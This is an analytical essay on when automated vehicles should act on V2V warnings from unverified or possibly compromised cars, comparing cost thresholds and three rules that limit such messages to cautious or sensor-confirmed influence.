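| | Stopped car about to cross a junction | Car on a busy motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Message | A vehicle is approaching from the side | The car ahead of the truck is braking hard |
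| Response | Wait a few more seconds | Brake hard |
| Cost of acting if it is false | $6 in lost time | 1 in 50 risk of a crash from behind: $2,400 |
| Cost of ignoring it if it is true | 1 in 20 risk of a crash: $6,000 | 1 in 100 extra risk of a crash: $1,200 |
| Act if *p* is above | 0.1% | 67% |

The stopped car should wait even if the message is almost certainly false, because waiting does little harm. NHTSA's simulations also suggest that nearly all of the warning's benefit comes from drivers who do not pull out. When a stopped driver pulled out despite the warning and crashed, the crash was only slightly milder than it was without the warning.

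If the car brakes for a false alarm on the motorway, a driver following closely may not stop in time. Ignoring a true warning adds fairly little risk in this example, because the car can still brake when the truck does. The car therefore needs good evidence before it brakes hard.

Gentler braking lowers the threshold. Suppose it reduces the risk of a crash from behind to 1 in 1,000, for an expected cost of $120, and provides a quarter of the benefit of hard braking, or $300. The threshold is then 120/420, or 29 percent. A warning that is too weak to justify hard braking can therefore justify gentler braking.

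### How likely a stranger's warning is to be true

The share of honest vehicles is roughly the right value of *p* for status messages, which every vehicle sends all the time, but not for warnings of rare events. If 999 vehicles in 1,000 are honest, using that share for warnings would make *p* 99.9 percent and imply that a car should nearly always brake.

Suppose an honest car brakes hard enough to send a warning four times a year, in line with 5GAA's assumption that such events happen a few times a year at most. The 999 honest cars then send 3,996 true warnings a year. If the one compromised car sends four false warnings a day, it sends 1,460 a year, so *p* is

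3,996/(3,996 + 1,460) ≈ 0.73.

This is just above the motorway threshold of 67 percent. At 20 false warnings a day, *p* falls to 35 percent, and the car should not brake hard on the warning alone. A very small number of compromised vehicles can therefore make hard-braking warnings unreliable. Misbehaviour detection would remove some false warnings, but also some true ones.

The car also has to estimate *p* from evidence. 5GAA's method gives an unknown vehicle a projected probability of 75 percent. That would pass the motorway threshold too, although the figure depends entirely on the vehicle's own claim.

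### What the calculation leaves out

Real emergencies happen in all kinds of traffic, but an attacker can wait to send a false warning until cars are moving fast and close together, when needless braking does the most damage. The average harm from a false alarm is therefore too low a value for *C*_false. An attacker may also send more false warnings once cars start to brake for them, so the policy that *p* was used to justify could itself lower *p*.

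Some people would also give more weight to crashes that a car causes than to crashes that it fails to prevent. Without V2V, the driver would not have received the warning anyway, whereas a crash caused by a false warning would not have happened. If crashes caused by false alarms count three times as much, the threshold for braking hard on the motorway rises from 67 to 86 percent. The threshold for waiting at the junction stays at 0.1 percent, because a false alarm there only delays the car.

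The opposite view is that both kinds of crash should count the same, because an injured person is equally badly off in either case. Manufacturers may lean towards the first view because they could be liable for what their cars do. NHTSA listed higher litigation costs among the effects it could not quantify.

5GAA's required trustworthiness level for data integrity has no counterpart to *C*_miss. The level gets stricter as the harm from false data increases, but it does not get more lenient when ignoring true data would be dangerous. 5GAA analyses missing messages separately, when it assesses whether messages will arrive. A manufacturer that used only the integrity level could set the same limit for a car waiting at a junction as for one braking on a motorway.

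### Three versions of the rule

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "depend". The rule has at least three versions:

- **No influence:** the car discards everything an unverified vehicle sends.
- **Influence only towards caution:** a message may make the car wait, slow down or leave a larger gap. It may never make the car speed up, close a gap or treat an area as clear.
- **Influence only after confirmation:** the car acts on a message only once its own sensors agree with it.

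The table shows how well each version withstands the main objections:

| Objection | No influence | Only towards caution | Only after confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a true warning can kill | Fails | Withstands it | Withstands it only if the sensors can see the hazard in time |
| Nearly every vehicle is a stranger | Fails | Withstands it for warnings, but not for platoons | Keeps only part of the benefit |
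| Braking for a false alarm can cause a crash | Withstands it | Withstands it only if braking is limited | Withstands it |
| A verified vehicle can be compromised later | Fails | Withstands it if the limit applies to every vehicle | Withstands it if the limit applies to every vehicle |

The *no influence* version prevents every crash that an unverified vehicle's messages could cause, but it also gives up the benefit of every true message. It is easiest to defend where acting on a false message is very dangerous and ignoring a true one does little harm. For example, a car that won't follow an unverified vehicle closely only has to leave a longer gap and use some extra fuel. The version is hardest to defend at a junction, where the car would ignore a warning even though heeding it would have almost no downside.

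One version of the rule lets unverified vehicles influence a car only towards caution. This keeps nearly all of the benefit that NHTSA estimated, because both warnings in that estimate only advise drivers not to go. It also rules out one of the most dangerous uses of shared perception, in which a car pulls out because data from an unverified vehicle shows an empty road.

The weakness of this version is that the cautious action isn't always obvious. Hard braking seems cautious for the car that brakes but is dangerous for the one behind, so this version needs to limit how hard and how long a car may brake in response to an unconfirmed message. A compromised vehicle could also keep a car waiting at a junction by repeatedly reporting traffic that isn't there. This is more a nuisance than a danger, unless the driver loses patience and starts to ignore the warnings.

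This version does not allow strangers to platoon at the usual short gaps. In the system by Garlichs and colleagues, falling trust only widens the gap, which is cautious, but the short starting gap already depends on honest messages.

Letting a car act on an unverified message only after its own sensors confirm it gives good protection against false alarms. The message can still help by indicating where the car should check for a hazard, and NHTSA notes that V2V data can help to validate a doubtful signal from a car's own sensor. The car might then brake a little earlier than it would without the message. However, this rule gives up most of the benefit NHTSA estimates, because the crashes in that estimate happen where the sensors have little or no view of the other vehicle.

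A car can combine the last two versions by slowing gently for an unconfirmed warning and braking hard only when its sensors confirm the hazard. This would be a stricter form of the graded braking that 5GAA suggests.

### Vehicles compromised after verification

All three versions leave open what a verified vehicle may do. If verification lifts every restriction, an attacker who takes over a car after the check can fully influence the cars around it. Veselsky and colleagues exclude attackers inside a vehicle from their analysis because such attackers could do far worse than fake trust. That is true for the compromised car and its passengers, but a false message can also harm people in other cars.

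Raya and colleagues would therefore judge the report and treat the sender's status as only one input. Defenders of verification can reply that a report is hardest to judge when only one vehicle can see the hazard, and that evidence about that vehicle may then be all the receiver has. Attestation doesn't rule out a later attack, but it makes a false message less likely and so raises *p*.

A system can meet both points if it treats a message from a verified vehicle as stronger evidence but applies the same limits to what any sender's message can do. A car that had verified the front car a few seconds earlier could brake harder for a warning from it than for one from an unverified car, but it would still release the brakes once its own sensors showed a clear road.
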